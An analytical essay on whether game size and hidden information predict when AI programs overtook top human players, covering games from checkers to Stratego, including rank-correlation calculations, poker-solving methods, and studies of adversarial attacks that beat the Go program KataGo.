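# Game Complexity as a Predictor of When AI Overtakes Humans, and Whether It Extends to Dangerous Capabilities

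## What do state-space size and game-tree complexity measure?

Game complexity refers to several measures of how large a game is. State-space size counts the positions a game can reach. Game-tree complexity counts the lines of play that a complete analysis of the opening position would have to cover. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used such counts since 1950, partly to judge which games a machine might master. The counts also seem to match the order in which programs beat the best human players, first at checkers, then at chess, and then at the East Asian board game Go. Chess is far larger than checkers, and Go is far larger still.

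Many people treat that sequence as a rule with two parts. The first is that AI overtakes humans later in games with more possible positions and in games where players hide information from one another, such as poker. The second is that the same pattern holds for real tasks in which a capable AI could do severe harm, such as hacking or virology. The first part could be true without the second, since the number of positions might predict the order in which AI overtakes humans at board games but have no bearing on virology.

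Both parts have some support in the teaching literature. In *Learning to Play*, a graduate textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2020) holds that games with more positions are in general harder for both people and computers. Plaat also describes chess as less close to real-world decisions than poker or StarCraft, a video game of war and economy in which each player sees only part of the map. A forecast about dangerous tasks would need this kind of link between games and real-world decisions, but Plaat's comparison is far from being such a forecast.

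### Counting positions

State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that play can reach from the start of a game. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994), a doctoral thesis whose definitions later surveys of the field have adopted, calculates this number for tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. The players alternate, so there must be as many crosses as noughts, or one more, which leaves 6,046. Play also stops when someone completes a line, and excluding the arrangements where a player has moved after losing leaves 5,478.

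Nobody can list the positions of a large game in this way, so researchers estimate how many there are. They choose a set of arrangements known to contain all the legal ones, sample it at random, and measure what fraction of the sample is legal. Allis tested the method on tic-tac-toe, where the answer was already known. Ten runs of a thousand samples each gave estimates between 4,920 and 5,983, with an average of 5,479.

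For Go, the starting set contains 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172, since each of the 361 points is empty, black or white. A position is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, found the exact number of legal positions, about 2.1 × 10^170, or 1.2% of the arrangements.

The number of possible chess positions is known only from estimates. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put it at roughly 10^43. Allis thought this too low and preferred a figure near 10^50, while Plaat uses 10^47. A more recent estimate by John Tromp and Peter Österlund is about 4.8 × 10^44, which is closer to Shannon's figure than to Allis's. These estimates differ by up to a factor of ten million, but that doesn't change the ranking of checkers, chess and Go, because checkers has about 10^18 positions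 and the gaps between the three games are far wider than the disagreement over chess.

### Counting lines of play

The other measure, game-tree complexity, uses a tree in which the opening position is the root and each legal move is a branch to a new position. It counts the end points of the shallowest search that tries every legal move at every turn and determines who wins from the opening position.

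Allis illustrates this with an imaginary chess position. White has 30 legal moves, and after each of them Black has 20 replies, at least one of which is checkmate. A search two plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) is enough to show that White has lost. That search has 30 × 20 = 600 end points. If a game started from that position, its game-tree complexity would be 600.

In real games the depth of that search is unknown. The usual estimate replaces it with the length of a typical game, and raises the branching factor, which is the average number of legal moves at a turn, to that power:

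game-tree complexity ≈ (branching factor)^(game length in plies)

In tic-tac-toe the number of choices shrinks by one each turn, so the estimate is 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880. Some games end before the board is full, so the exact number of different games is lower, at 255,168. That is still about 47 times the number of positions, because players can reach the same position through different orders of moves, and it appears in the tree once for each order.

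For chess, Allis assumes 35 legal moves a turn and 80 plies a game, which gives a game-tree complexity of 35^80, or about 10^123. For Go, 250 legal moves a turn over 150 plies gives 250^150, or about 10^360.

These exponents are rough because they are proportional to the assumed game length, so a modest change in that length shifts the result by many orders of magnitude. Professional Go games average about 211 moves by one count, and 250^211 is about 9 × 10^505, which is why many reference tables list Go at 10^505. The two Go figures differ only in the assumed game length. If chess games lasted 70 plies instead of 80, the same arithmetic would give about 10^108. Shannon's figure for chess was 10^120, based on about 30 legal moves a turn, which he rounded to a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, over 40 pairs. The number of conceivable Go games, including absurd ones that no two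 players would produce, is a different quantity and is at least 10 to the power of 10^108.

The table below gives Allis's estimates of both measures. Othello is a game of flipping discs, gomoku is five-in-a-row on a 15 × 15 board, and nine men's morris is an old European game of forming rows of three.

| Game | Positions | End points of the game tree |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 10^14 | 10^21 |
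| Checkers | 10^18 | 10^31 |
| Nine men's morris | 10^10 | 10^50 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 |
| Gomoku | 10^105 | 10^70 |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 |
| Go | 10^172 (upper bound) | 10^360 |

The two measures rank some games differently. Gomoku has vastly more positions than chess but a much smaller tree, and nine men's morris has the fewest positions in the table but a larger tree than checkers. "Larger games fall later" is therefore two hypotheses, one for each measure. Both give the same order for checkers, chess and Go, so testing those three games alone cannot distinguish between them.

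A computer can work out and store the value of every position in a game only if the game has few enough positions. Allis put the limit at about 10^11 positions in 1994, and Hsu (2024), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, says it has been about 10^13 since 2007. The size of the game tree matters more for programs that search forward from the opening. Hsu concludes that tree size is more important than the number of positions for working out a game's result under perfect play.

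Computer scientists also sort games into complexity classes, which are easy to confuse with size. A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed to find the winner grows as the board grows, so it applies to games such as chess or Go generalised to an n × n board. Generalised checkers and chess are EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed grows exponentially with the board and that the problem is as hard as any that exponential time can solve. As Tromp and Farnebäck recount, J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the basic rule against immediate repetition. Othello and gomoku belong to PSPACE, the class of problems for which the memory needed grows only as a power of the board's size. These classes don't meaningfully apply to a board of fixed size, such as that of ordinary chess, because a finite table could in principle list the best move for every position.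 Checkers and Go share a class, so the class cannot explain why AI overtook humans at checkers long before it did at Go.

### Hidden information

Checkers, chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which every player sees the whole state of the game. Bridge is a game of hidden (or imperfect) information, because during the bidding a player sees 13 cards and does not know how the other 39 are distributed. Simultaneous moves also hide information, since neither player knows what the other will choose. Dice alone do not, because both backgammon players see the same board and the same roll.

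A very small poker game shows why this changes the problem. The deck has two cards, an ace and a queen, and each of two players puts one chip in the pot. One player, the bettor, draws a card and looks at it. The other, the caller, gets no card. The bettor either folds and loses the chip, or bets one more. The caller then folds or matches the bet. If the caller matches it, the bettor wins the pot with the ace and loses it with the queen.

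After a bet, the game is in one of two states, depending on whether the bettor has the ace or is bluffing with the queen. The caller cannot tell which, so must follow the same plan in both. The two states form an information set, meaning all the states that a player cannot tell apart from what they have seen.

If the bettor always bets with the ace and never bluffs, the caller will learn to fold to every bet, and the bettor breaks even over many hands. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller will match every bet, and the bettor breaks even again. The bettor does best by bluffing with the queen one time in three, at random. The caller's best response is to match two bets in three, and the bettor then wins a third of a chip per hand on average. Neither player can gain by changing plan alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

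In a game of perfect information, every position has at least one move that secures the best attainable result. Müller (2023) points out in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* that hidden information generally calls for randomised play like the bettor's. The right action with the queen depends on what the bettor would have done with the ace, so a program cannot analyse the position in isolation. This game has only a handful of states, so its difficulty comes from hidden information rather than size. A rule based on both factors needs evidence for each.

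### Solved games, superhuman programs and expert level

"Mastering" a game can mean several things, and the measures above bear on them very unevenly. The most demanding is to solve it, which means establishing the outcome under perfect play. Allis separates three grades:

- In an ultra-weakly solved game, the outcome from the start is known, though perhaps not how to achieve it. Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, is a proven win for the first player, but the proof contains no winning strategy.
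- In a weakly solved game, there is also a practical strategy that secures the outcome from the start.
- In a strongly solved game, there is such a strategy from every legal position, including positions that only bad play would produce.

A program can be superhuman, meaning reliably better than the best human players under stated match conditions, at a game that nobody has solved. Othello programs were playing at the level of the world champion by 1980, according to Allis, but Hiroki Takizawa's proof that perfect play leads to a draw came only in 2023 and required searching about 10^18 positions. According to Müller, solving a game takes much more computation than playing it well because a solver has to refute every move available to the losing side, including moves that no sensible opponent would make, while a strong player can look at only a few promising moves for each side.

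Shannon made much the same distinction in 1950, in the paper that contains the 10^120 figure. A machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, so perfect play was infeasible. Shannon instead proposed a program that would play skilfully, perhaps as well as a good human, by looking a limited number of moves ahead and roughly scoring each position. The 10^120 figure therefore indicates how much computation perfect play would take, which Shannon's proposed program was designed to avoid. The figure's definition gives no reason to think it also predicts when a program will beat the champion.

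The scale in Hsu's survey includes two levels below superhuman play, "grand master" for programs that beat most human players and "world champion" for those that equal the best. Programs that are clearly better than the best humans are "over champion". Headlines about games usually concern the top of this scale. For dangerous tasks, the level that matters is often lower, because an attacker with the help of an ordinary competent specialist may already be able to do great harm. A fair comparison has to use the same threshold for games and real tasks. Otherwise AI will seem to arrive earlier at real tasks merely because the threshold is lower.

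The dangerous capabilities compared here are abilities that could cause severe harm if people misused them or lost control of the system that has them. Hacking means finding flaws in software and using them to break into computers. Automated AI research means designing and running the experiments that produce better AI. In biology, the main concern is virology, particularly the practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, possibly on a mass scale. Forecasting world events is a useful further comparison because people and programs can answer the same questions and be scored on the same scale. None of these tasks has a board or an agreed list of legal moves, so there is no obvious equivalent of even the simple count for tic-tac-toe.

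## Did perfect-information games fall to AI in order of size?

Perfect-information games fell to AI roughly in order of size. Programs passed the best humans at checkers, chess and Othello in the 1990s, and at shogi (Japanese chess), Go, Arimaa and Hex between 2015 and 2020. The later games are mostly larger, but seven games make a small sample, and the strength of the pattern depends on which measure of size one uses and how one treats Hex.

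For each game, the table gives the match that best marks when AI overtook humans. The sizes for checkers, Othello and chess and the tree size for Go come from Allis, and the others are commonly cited later estimates. The table also includes backgammon, which uses dice.

| Game | Positions | Game tree | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 10^20 | 10^144 | 1993–1998 | TD-Gammon came close to level with top players |
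| Checkers | 10^18 | 10^31 | August 1994 | Chinook took the title when Marion Tinsley withdrew |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | May 1997 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | August 1997 | Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami 6–0 |
| Arimaa | 10^43 | 10^402 | April 2015 | Sharp beat three human defenders 7–2 |
| Shogi | 10^71 | 10^226 | May 2017 | Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato 2–0 |
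| Go | 10^170 | 10^360 | May 2017 | AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 |
| Hex | 10^57 (11 × 11 board) | 10^98 (11 × 11 board) | January 2020 | Polygames beat a top-ranked player on a 19 × 19 board |

### How firm the dates are

Most of these dates are open to dispute. Chinook never won a match against Tinsley, the dominant checkers player of the century. Tinsley beat it 4–2 with 33 draws in 1992, and the 1994 rematch stood at six draws when he withdrew because of illness. Chinook then beat Don Lafferty, the next strongest player, 1–0 with 31 draws in January 1995. The Othello date is much more doubtful, because the decisive match came 17 years after programs had, by Allis's account, reached the world champion's level. The 1997 date may therefore reflect when someone arranged a match more than when programs became stronger.

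Deep Blue's win over six games does not prove that it was the better chess player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006 as a better date for when AI overtook humans. That year the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, while Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was at 2851. Shogi also has several possible dates. Lipton and Regan wrote in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) that humans were "still barely fending off computers" at shogi. Japan's Information Processing Society declared in 2015 that programs had probably overtaken the top professionals, and in 2017 Ponanza beat Sato, who held the Meijin title.

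AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo then played three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, on 23–27 May 2017, according to the list of human–computer games at computer-go.info. Three games are weak evidence on their own, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, also considers a version of AlphaGo from October 2017, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half, which makes 2017 a reasonable date for AI overtaking the best human players.

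Backgammon has no clear date when AI overtook humans, because luck decides so many games. The program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion Luigi Villa 7–1 in 1979, but its author, Hans Berliner, concluded that Villa had played better. TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro that learned by playing against itself, lost a 40-game series to a leading player by one point in the early 1990s, and a 100-game series by eight points in 1998.

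### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation ranks the seven games without dice by tree size and again by date, then squares the differences. Chess and Othello share a year, as do shogi and Go, so the games in each pair get the same average date rank.

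| Game | Rank by tree size | Rank by date | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Othello | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hex | 3 | 7 | −4 | 16 |
| Chess | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Shogi | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Go | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Arimaa | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 28. With n = 7 games:

correlation = 1 − (6 × 28) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 168/336 = 0.50

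Fully correcting for tied ranks changes this figure and the results below by no more than 0.01. Using 10^505 instead of 10^360 for the size of Go's game tree moves Go above Arimaa and raises the figure to 0.55.

Hex alone contributes 16 of the 28, but its row in the table mixes two board sizes. The usual size figures are for an 11 × 11 board, while the 2020 win was on a 19 × 19 board, which has as many cells as a Go board has points. Counted the same way, 19 × 19 Hex has about 10^171 positions, roughly as many as Go. Its game tree is harder to estimate. A game on the smaller board lasts about 50 plies. If length grows with the board's width, a 19 × 19 game lasts about 86 plies with some 318 legal moves a turn, and the tree has about 10^215 end points. If length grows with the board's area, the tree has about 10^366. Both estimates are far larger than the tree for chess, so Hex is a much weaker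 exception than it first appears.

| Games included | Correlation of date with tree size | Correlation of date with positions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven games, Hex sized as 11 × 11 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Six games, without Hex | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Seven games, Hex sized as 19 × 19 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.91 |
| First row plus backgammon | 0.36 to 0.55 | 0.79 to 0.86 |

The ranges in the third row come from the two estimates of the Hex tree, and the ranges in the last row come from dating backgammon to either 1993 or 1998. In every version, the number of positions matches the dates better than tree size does. This is a little surprising, because tree size matters more for forward search.

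Seven games support only a modest conclusion. If size had no bearing on date, a correlation of 0.79 or more in either direction would still occur about one time in twenty. The correlations for number of positions are mostly above that level, and those for tree size are mostly below it. The dates also form two clusters, 1994–1997 and 2015–2020, with nearly 18 years between them. Most of the correlation arises because the games in the second cluster are larger. Within the clusters, tree size predicts little. Chess came slightly before Othello despite having a larger tree, and Arimaa, which has the largest tree if Allis's figure for Go is used, came first in the later cluster.

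### Backgammon and Arimaa

Backgammon has a larger game tree than chess because the tree includes the dice rolls. There are 21 distinct rolls, each with about 20 legal plays, so a program that looks one turn ahead faces several hundred branches. Human players face the same branches and cannot look far ahead either. TD-Gammon searched only two or three plies and used a neural network to judge the resulting positions. Its judgement was good enough to match the best players, and the size of the tree beyond those few plies made little difference.

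Arimaa is a more deliberate test because Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented it in 2002, after Deep Blue's victory, as a game that people could play with a chess set but computers would find hard. Players can take up to four single steps a turn, divided among the pieces as they like, which gives about 17,000 legal moves a turn, compared with 35 in chess. Syed offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human player before 2020 (Syed, 2015). A program won the prize on 18 April 2015, according to the official Arimaa site.

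The winner was David Wu's program Sharp. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu attributes the game's difficulty for computers only partly to branching, since "high branching factors affect humans as well". He gives more weight to how slowly the board changes relative to the number of moves available. Pieces move one square at a time, so people can plan ahead and remember their assessment of one area while play continues elsewhere. Captures are also harder to force than in chess, which leaves fewer short tactical sequences for a computer to calculate.

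Sharp nevertheless had the same basic design as a chess program. It used alpha-beta search, which looks ahead move by move and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. The advance in 2015 came largely from better guesses about which moves were promising, which let the program spend much less time on the rest. Between the 2014 and 2015 competitions it gained about 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system chess uses, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one against the earlier version. Wu wrote that Sharp was at least close to the top players and had probably needed some luck, but did not claim that it was clearly superhuman. A stricter threshold would give Arimaa a later date. Because Arimaa has the largest tree of the seven games but only the third-fewest positions, moving its date to 2017, level with shogi and Go, would raise the correlation with tree size from 0.50 to nearly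 0.6 and lower the correlation with the number of positions from 0.82 to about 0.7.

### Did effort and prize money set the dates?

Perhaps programs passed humans first at the games that attracted the most work. Chess fits this explanation. Researchers had worked on it since the 1950s, IBM built special chips for Deep Blue, and there was a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. In the 1990s cluster, only backgammon has a larger tree than chess, yet programs mastered chess no later than they mastered Othello, which has a much smaller tree.

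Claude Shannon and E. F. Moore built a machine to play Hex in 1950, but the first strong algorithm came only in 2000, according to *HEX and Neurodynamic Programming* (2020). The University of Alberta's teaching notes, *hexwiki (with some Piet Hein puzzles)*, estimate that MoHex, then the leading program, took ten person-years of work, and describe it as "superhuman(?)" on the 11 × 11 board. *Mohex Wins 2015 Hex 11×11 and Hex 13×13 Tournaments* reports that programs won all four games against a human player at those tournaments. Using these results to date 11 × 11 Hex to 2015 would raise the correlation with tree size from 0.50 to 0.76. However, Gao (2020), in *Search and Learning Algorithms for Two-Player Games*, recalls being surprised that nobody had produced a superhuman Hex program, given the game's simple rules.

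The 19 × 19 Hex win came soon after a team applied the general learning method from AlphaGo's successors. In *Polygames*, Cazenave, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that their program beat Arek Kulczycki, who was ranked first on the server where Hex players compete. The journal version reports that top performance typically required nine days of training on 500 graphics processors.

The same team's results at Havannah are better evidence for effort as the explanation, because here the board sizes do match. Havannah is a relative of Hex that its inventor designed to be hard for computers. Cazenave and colleagues won five games out of six against two of the top four players on the server, on a board of 169 cells. That board has at most 3^169, or about 10^81, arrangements of pieces, a tiny fraction of the number for Go. Programs still reached this level more than two years later than at Go.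 The small number of people working on Havannah can explain this delay, but the game's size cannot.

Prize money explains less. The Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki offered more than a million dollars for a Go program that could beat a strong human player, and the offer expired in 2000 with no winner. Arimaa's much smaller prize went to a single programmer who had entered the contest for seven years, according to a profile by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school. Effort can explain this case only if we count the decades of chess research that the winning program, Sharp, drew on, and perhaps the small number of people who had played the 13-year-old game seriously. But the explanation is then hard to test, because almost every game program draws on work done for other games. A lack of effort seems a good explanation for the long wait at Hex and Havannah, but it doesn't explain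 why Ing's prize didn't produce a strong Go program in the 1990s. The methods of the time were inadequate for Go at any likely level of funding.

### Measuring the human side

Position counts describe only the game, but the date at which AI overtakes humans also depends on the players, and a larger game may be harder for people too. Lipton and Regan make this argument, writing that "raw complexity taxes carbon and silicon equally". They think other features favour one side or the other, such as the length of tactical sequences and the number of reasonable moves in a typical position.

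Lipton and Regan also describe a rival measure, game depth, from a 1990 book by László Mérő. Two players are one class apart if the stronger expects to score 75% against the weaker, and a game's depth is the number of classes between an adult beginner and the world champion. In chess, one class is about 200 Elo points. A beginner is rated about 600 and Kasparov was rated 2800 in 1990, so the depth of chess is (2800 − 600) / 200 = 11. Quoting from memory, they give depths of 10 for checkers and backgammon, 14 for shogi and 25 for Go.

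Those five values put the games in nearly the right order and, unlike tree size, place backgammon beside checkers. Depth was much worse at predicting how long the wait would be. Extending the pace of computer chess to the 11 classes between shogi and Go gave 99 years, a figure Lipton and Regan mentioned to warn Go players against relying on it. AlphaGo beat Lee less than 15 months later. The definition of depth also has problems. Depth changes depending on whether a match counts as one game or ten, and adding a coin flip that decides half of all games reduces any game to a depth of 1.

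AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the range of human skill, from beginner level in 1957 to Rybka in 2006, though the 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source. Grace finds that Go programs took more than 30 years, because they were already better than beginners by 1987 and passed the best humans in 2017. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing took at most 49 years. Go therefore took no longer than chess, despite having a vastly larger game tree and about twice the depth. On these dates, work on Go began and finished 11 years later than work on chess, so the later start could explain the entire gap between the two games.

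### How secure is AI's lead at Go?

A program can be far better than any human in ordinary play and still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with Wu's KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

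Amateurs easily beat the attacking program at Go. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time, and the attacker captures it. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Retraining has only partly fixed the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a follow-up study, found that after KataGo's developer added examples of ring attacks to its training, new ring attacks in 2024 still won 65% of games against a version from December 2023 and 56% against a version from May 2024.

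Go's size also affects how reliable a program can be, which match dates do not capture. No program can examine more than a minute share of Go's 10^170 positions, so some serious errors will remain in positions it does not meet in training. "Superhuman" therefore describes a program's results against people who are trying to play good Go, and the program may still lose to someone who has studied it for flaws.

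A match in July 2026 tested KataGo against ordinary strong play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He had five hours of thinking time, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In an interview with Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse valued the handicap at about 18.5 points and said that another leading program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals.

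Shin started 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, losing only about seven points over the whole game. Taken literally, that suggests Shin could have stayed close with just the advantage of moving first, but Morse did not believe it. The organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play aggressively when it gives a handicap, and they plan to turn them up in future matches.

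## Did hidden information delay AI?

Hidden information probably delayed AI, but programs still won at poker about as early as at Go. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017, ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and four months before it beat Ke Jie. AI didn't overtake humans at Stratego, a board game in which each player conceals the ranks of 40 pieces, until 2025. Poker and Stratego both hide information, so its presence alone cannot explain the eight-year gap, but the amount might. A poker opponent holds one of about a thousand possible hands, while a Stratego opponent can set up the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

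### Why a bluff has no fixed value

A chess move is as good as the position it leads to. In poker, a move's value also depends on how often the player makes it, as Brown and Sandholm (2018) point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, their account of Libratus.

The two-card game described earlier shows this. A bluff with the queen wins one chip if the caller folds and loses two if the caller matches the bet. In the table, the bettor always bets with the ace, and the caller, having learned how often the bettor bluffs, makes the best possible reply.

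| How often the bettor bluffs with the queen | Caller's best reply | Value of a bluff, in chips | Bettor's average result per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 5 | Fold | +1 | 0.20 |
| 1 time in 3 | Both replies do equally well | Depends on the reply | 0.33 |
| 1 time in 2 | Match | −2 | 0.25 |
| Always | Match | −2 | 0 |

The bettor has the same card and makes the same bet in every row, but the bluff gains one chip in the top row and loses two in the bottom row.

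This is a problem for the kind of search that worked in chess and Go, which relies on giving each position a fixed score. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice is worth zero on average, so the scores from a one-move search don't favor the correct mixture over playing rock every time. But those scores are correct only if the opponent never adapts. If the program always plays rock, the opponent can switch to paper and win every game.

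### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The strongest poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, which finds the right frequencies through self-play. At each decision point, the program keeps a running total for every action, called its regret, of how much better it would have done by choosing that action than by following its current strategy. The next time it reaches that decision, it chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. The method is called "counterfactual" because the program must also work out the payoffs of actions it did not take.

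In the two-card game, suppose the bettor starts by bluffing with the queen half the time and the caller starts by matching half of all bets.

1. In round one, a bluff is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5 chips and folding is worth −1, so the bettor's current strategy averages −0.75. The regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for folding. The bettor will therefore always bluff in the next round. The same calculation leads the caller to match every bet.
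2. In round two, a bluff is worth −2, which is also what the bettor's strategy now averages, and folding is worth −1. That adds nothing to the regret for bluffing and adds 1 to the regret for folding. The totals are now 0.25 and 0.75.
3. In round three, the bettor bluffs a quarter of the time.

The frequencies keep fluctuating, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium of bluffing one time in three and matching bets two times in three. Libratus used a version that samples hands instead of going through them all and usually skips actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times as fast.

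The method needs to store totals for every decision point, so the size of the game matters here. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the two-player game has just under 10^14 decision points. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program Polaris beat a team of professionals at this game in 2008 and that another program, Cepheus, essentially solved it in 2015. No-limit hold'em lets players bet any whole number of chips they have, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160.

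For years, programmers dealt with this by solving a smaller game and translating the result. They rounded a bet of $101 to $100 and treated similar hands as identical, which left around 10^14 situations. One such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 0.091 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and professionals consider a margin of 0.05 sizable. Four other programs of this type could be beaten by more than 3 big blinds per hand, which is four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

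### Searching with every possible hand in view

DeepStack and Libratus overcame this by searching during play, as chess programs do, but with extra bookkeeping for the hidden cards.

DeepStack searches over public states, which consist of the face-up cards and the bets so far. It keeps two lists, each with an entry for every possible private hand. One gives the probability that DeepStack holds that hand, given how it has played. The other gives an upper limit on what the opponent can expect to win with that hand. When DeepStack has to act, it runs counterfactual regret minimisation on the next part of the game and looks for a strategy that keeps the opponent's expected winnings with each hand within the limit. It then acts, updates the lists and discards the strategy. The limits prevent the opponent from gaining by having played differently earlier.

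Calculating to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack stops after a few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. The network's inputs are the pot, the face-up cards and both players' probabilities for all their hands, whereas a chess program's network needs only the position. It returns a separate value for each hand. Looking only four actions ahead cuts the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it further, to about 10^7, which one graphics card could handle in under five seconds.

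Libratus instead prepared a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game, and worked out finer strategies during play, starting no later than the third of the four betting rounds. It calculated these by solving a modified game in which the opponent receives a random hand and chooses either to play on or to take the hand's value under the blueprint. The opponent gains by playing on only if the new strategy is weaker than the blueprint against that hand, so the solution tends to avoid such weaknesses. A third component filled gaps in the blueprint, choosing which ones to fill based on the bets opponents actually made.

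DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in November and December 2016 and won by 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands. However, only 11 of the players completed the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for, and they were not specialists in the two-player game. Libratus is better evidence of superhuman play. It played 120,000 hands against four top specialists, with a $200,000 prize pool, and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

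With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even, but *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes a program, Pluribus, that won at six-player no-limit hold'em. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against a pool of 13 professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a correction for luck, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is just under two standard errors above zero, so this result alone is much less conclusive than the one for Libratus. In a separate test, two leading professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won again.

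### From 1,326 hands to 10^33 arrangements

The poker programs need a number for every hand a player might hold. There are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible two-card hands, and about 1.6 million ways to deal a hand to each of two players. A computer can go through all of these many times in a few seconds.

In Stratego, the aim is to capture the opponent's flag. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of 12 types, and a piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Eight of the pieces are scouts, six are bombs, five are miners, and other types have between one and four. The number of distinct arrangements is

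40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

Storing one byte for each would take more than a billion trillion terabytes, so poker's search methods cannot store their lists at the start of a Stratego game. Gabriele Farina, who worked on the program that eventually succeeded, said in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) that the poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting". *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66 as the number of ways to arrange both players' pieces together.

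Perolat's team at DeepMind built its Stratego program, DeepNash, without search. DeepMind (2022) wrote that "game tree search" was not sufficiently scalable for Stratego. DeepNash relied entirely on self-play, which can go round in circles in games with hidden information because each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy. In rock paper scissors, for example, one player switches to paper to beat rock, the other switches to scissors, and the first goes back to rock. DeepNash's training penalised departures from a reference strategy, which made the process settle. The settled strategy then became the new reference, and the process was repeated until the strategy was close to an equilibrium.

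DeepNash played at expert level but was not superhuman. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place in the site's rankings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) notes, most serious players had already left Gravon and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played against it won.

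### Fog of war chess

Fog of war chess is ordinary chess except that players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, estimate that there are often a million positions, and sometimes a billion, that a player cannot tell apart.

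Poker-style search needs an even larger set. To predict the opponent, it must include positions that the opponent considers possible, then positions that the opponent thinks the player considers possible, and so on. The set stops growing at 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player poker, but it can reach 10^18 positions in fog of war chess.

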